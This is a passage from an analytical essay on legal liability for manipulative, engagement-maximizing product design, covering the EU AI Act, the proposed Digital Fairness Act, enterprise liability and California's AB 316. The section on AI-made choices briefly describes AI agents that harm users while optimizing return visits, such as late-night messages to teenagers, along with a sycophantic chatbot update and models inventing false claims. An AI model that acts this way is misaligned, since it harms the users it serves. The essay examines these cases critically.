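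The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, prohibits AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the wording about effect was added after the initial proposal to extend the ban to cases where nobody intended to modify behaviour.

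However, the ban covers only techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and the last phrase seems to require intent. DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines states that no human has to intend the deception, as long as the system uses the technique. Holla's *The AI Act explained* adds that the ban applies even if a system picked up manipulative techniques as an unintended result of its training. On this reading, "purposefully" describes how the technique works rather than anyone's intent. The guidelines do not bind judges, so a court could still read the word as requiring intent.

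The system must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29* describes significant harm as an important adverse effect on health or finances. Much product overshoot would not qualify. Losing an hour of sleep or gaining a quarter of an ounce in a week may be trivial, even if the weekly effects add up to serious harm over several years.

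### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would address some of these gaps, but as of early December 2026 it is still a proposal, published on November 11. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If they pass it in its present form, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. It and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, as Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

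One article of the EU Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the trader intended. Stanciuc reports in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that another would require an off switch for features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. The foreseeability test resembles negligence, so a company could not escape it just by showing that a feature came from blind testing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. Consumer law could then apply to a free video app even if nobody buys anything.

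Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the Commission considered requiring addictive features to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She fears that an off switch will repeat the problem with cookie banners, with users clicking through confusing settings. In a public consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action wanted users to opt in to addictive features, though this group is hardly typical of the public.

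The technology think tank ITIF (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. These objections are serious for a ban but less so for an off switch, because people who like the feature can keep it. The greater danger is that the switch will do too little, since, like voluntary spending limits in casinos, it helps only those who decide to use it.

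The Commission estimates that the measures could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). That is about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that the estimate includes the value of lost time, which is difficult to price.

### Making the maker pay

All the effects-based laws above still require someone to identify the harmful practice, which is difficult if market selection produced it and nobody understands how it works. Hanson and Kysar, who argued that competition makes manufacturers behave as if they understood their customers' biases, proposed enterprise liability, which avoids this problem. Under it, a manufacturer pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless, knew of the harm or understood it.

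If a $10 gadget causes an average of $4 of harm, enterprise liability pushes its price towards $14. Customers then pay for the danger even if they underestimate it, and the maker gains nothing by making the gadget seem safer than it is. The maker also has a reason to look for safer versions, even if no outsider could say what it should have done differently.

On the overshoot curve, a product with appeal x brings in sales of x and does harm of x²/4. If the maker earns one unit of profit for each unit of sales and pays a share r of the harm, its profit is

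P(x) = x − rx²/4,

which peaks at x = 2/r. A maker that pays for all the harm earns most at x = 2, which is also the best point for the user. Tests that selected for profit would stop there without anyone understanding why. If the maker pays for 80% of the harm, its profit peaks at x = 2.5. If it pays for half, the peak moves to x = 4, where the product does the user no good (leaving compensation aside).

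For liability to work inside a company, its cost has to show up in the company's tests. A two-week test of the late-night message will not include a lawsuit that arrives six years later. The company would have to estimate each variant's future legal costs and subtract them from its score. Otherwise, liability has to work by driving careless firms out of business, which is much slower.

### Costs and users' choices

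The legal scholars Jeffrey Rachlinski and James Henderson opposed enterprise liability. Hanson and Kysar's reply lists their objections: less manipulation occurs than Hanson and Kysar claim, existing law can deal with it, and enterprise liability would be unworkable. Rachlinski and Henderson also warned that enterprise liability might backfire by encouraging manufacturers to use fear to oversell safety. Hanson and Kysar answered each point and concluded that their case was still "remarkably strong".

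The practical difficulty is the most serious for these products. Courts would need to know how much harm each product did, and the man whose lawsuit over ultra-processed food failed could not connect his illness to particular products. California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. But the companies had all made DES to the same formula, whereas crackers, sausages and soft drinks differ, as do people's diets.

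Another objection is that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. If 2% of an app's users each suffer $1,000 of harm, full liability costs $20 per user, and people who watch one episode on Sundays would help pay for the harm to those who watch all night. Courts often address this by reducing an award when the injured person was partly to blame. But if they cut every award by half, r falls to 1/2 and the most profitable product moves back to x = 4. The reduction is also hard to justify when the product works by weakening the user's self-control, although it seems fair for someone who knew the risk and could easily have stopped.

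### When design is also speech

Critics also object that lawsuits about the design of online platforms are really lawsuits about speech. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that kept its endless feed, autoplay and notifications but showed only videos of paint drying. He concludes that the features matter only because of the content they deliver, and that lawsuits over design will make Section 230 irrelevant. Every website has to arrange its users' posts somehow, so he expects small sites to suffer as well as Meta.

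The example shows that design does no harm without content, but design could still make a difference. A company could randomly assign users to watch the same videos with or without autoplay. If those with autoplay slept less, autoplay would be the cause. This test works less well for personalised recommendations, because changing the algorithm also changes which videos people see. Masnick's worry about small sites is more convincing, since the owner of a hobby forum may not be able to afford to defend a lawsuit, even one she would win.

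The free speech defence is also hard to combine with the claim that nobody intended anything. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects platforms when they apply their own standards to decide what to show. The majority left open whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A company that says its feed only shows people what they click on may therefore look less guilty of exploitation but have a weaker claim to editorial judgement.

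### When an AI system made the choice

If an AI agent wrote, tested and released the late-night message, the company might argue that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts that the airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

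California's AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law took effect on January 1, 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). The committee knew of no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law mostly prevents a future problem.

The law does not make companies liable for everything their AI systems do. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet had worried that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final version lets defendants argue about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. Plaintiffs still have to prove their whole case, which usually means proving negligence.

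The best remaining defence for a company that selects blindly is therefore that it could not have foreseen the harm. The video company could say that nobody would have predicted that an AI agent would discover that teenagers are easiest to reach at 11:30 at night. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. After ChatGPT's sycophantic update and the experiments with AI-written shop pages, a company that tells an AI system to maximise return visits can foresee that some of the system's methods will be bad for users.

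Several people could have prevented the harm, but they had different opportunities to do so.

| | Could they foresee the harm? | Could they choose another metric? | Could they stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | In general, by testing it on typical business tasks | Only in training the model | Only by restricting how customers use it |
| Executives of the video company | In general, if they ask for evidence | Yes | Yes |
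| Engineer who reviews the tests | Only if the results include some measure of harm | Rarely | Yes, but perhaps not a hundred times a week |
| Teenager who gets the message | Perhaps, after a few bad nights | No | No, but she can turn off notifications |

Only the executives have a real opportunity to do all three. They are responsible even if they never heard of the message, because they chose to reward return visits and could have asked for a measure of harm as well. The engineer has much less responsibility if his screen shows only viewing figures, but more if he ignored a warning. The developer's share depends on what it knew and what it told its customers. For example, a developer should at least warn customers if its model often invents false claims unless told to be honest.

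Dividing the fault will sometimes be arbitrary. In Affonso's simulated market, for example, neither the platform nor the sellers alone would have caused all of the shopper's loss.

### What intent still changes

A company that exploits people on purpose deserves more blame than one that does so by accident, even if the harm is the same. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". Intent also helps predict future behavior, because someone who wants to exploit people will look for another way if the first one fails. Penalties in American law reflect the difference between deliberate and accidental harm.

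| Remedy | What someone usually has to prove |
|---|---|
| Federal order to stop a deceptive practice | That the practice is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters |
| Compensation for negligence | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the harm |
| Civil penalties for breaking a Federal Trade Commission rule | That the company knew, or must have known, that it was breaking the rule |
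| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud, by clear and convincing evidence |

When a regulator bans one feature, an optimizer may find a substitute without any intent to exploit anyone. If the law forbids late-night messages, the next round of tests may favour a cliffhanger at the end of the last evening episode. Punishing a manager won't prevent this unless the company also changes what it measures. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would partly address substitutes by letting the Commission add new dark patterns to the blacklist and by banning conduct that undermines compliance.

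Economists also justify large awards as a way to make companies pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they intended it. If only one victim in four sues successfully, a company that pays ordinary compensation covers a quarter of the harm, and awards of four times each successful victim's harm would make it cover the whole. Harm that nobody planned may be especially hard for victims to trace, so this argument could favour the largest multiples for products shaped by blind market selection. California law instead reserves punitive damages for conscious wrongdoing.

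Penalties that rise with knowledge can also discourage companies from studying harm. If the video company surveys its users' sleep, the results may help a plaintiff prove conscious disregard. Rules that treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge reduce this problem, but they don't apply to a company that never thought to study the harm. Under enterprise liability, the company would pay for the lost sleep whether or not it ran the survey, and the survey might help it pay less by showing it how to reduce the harm.
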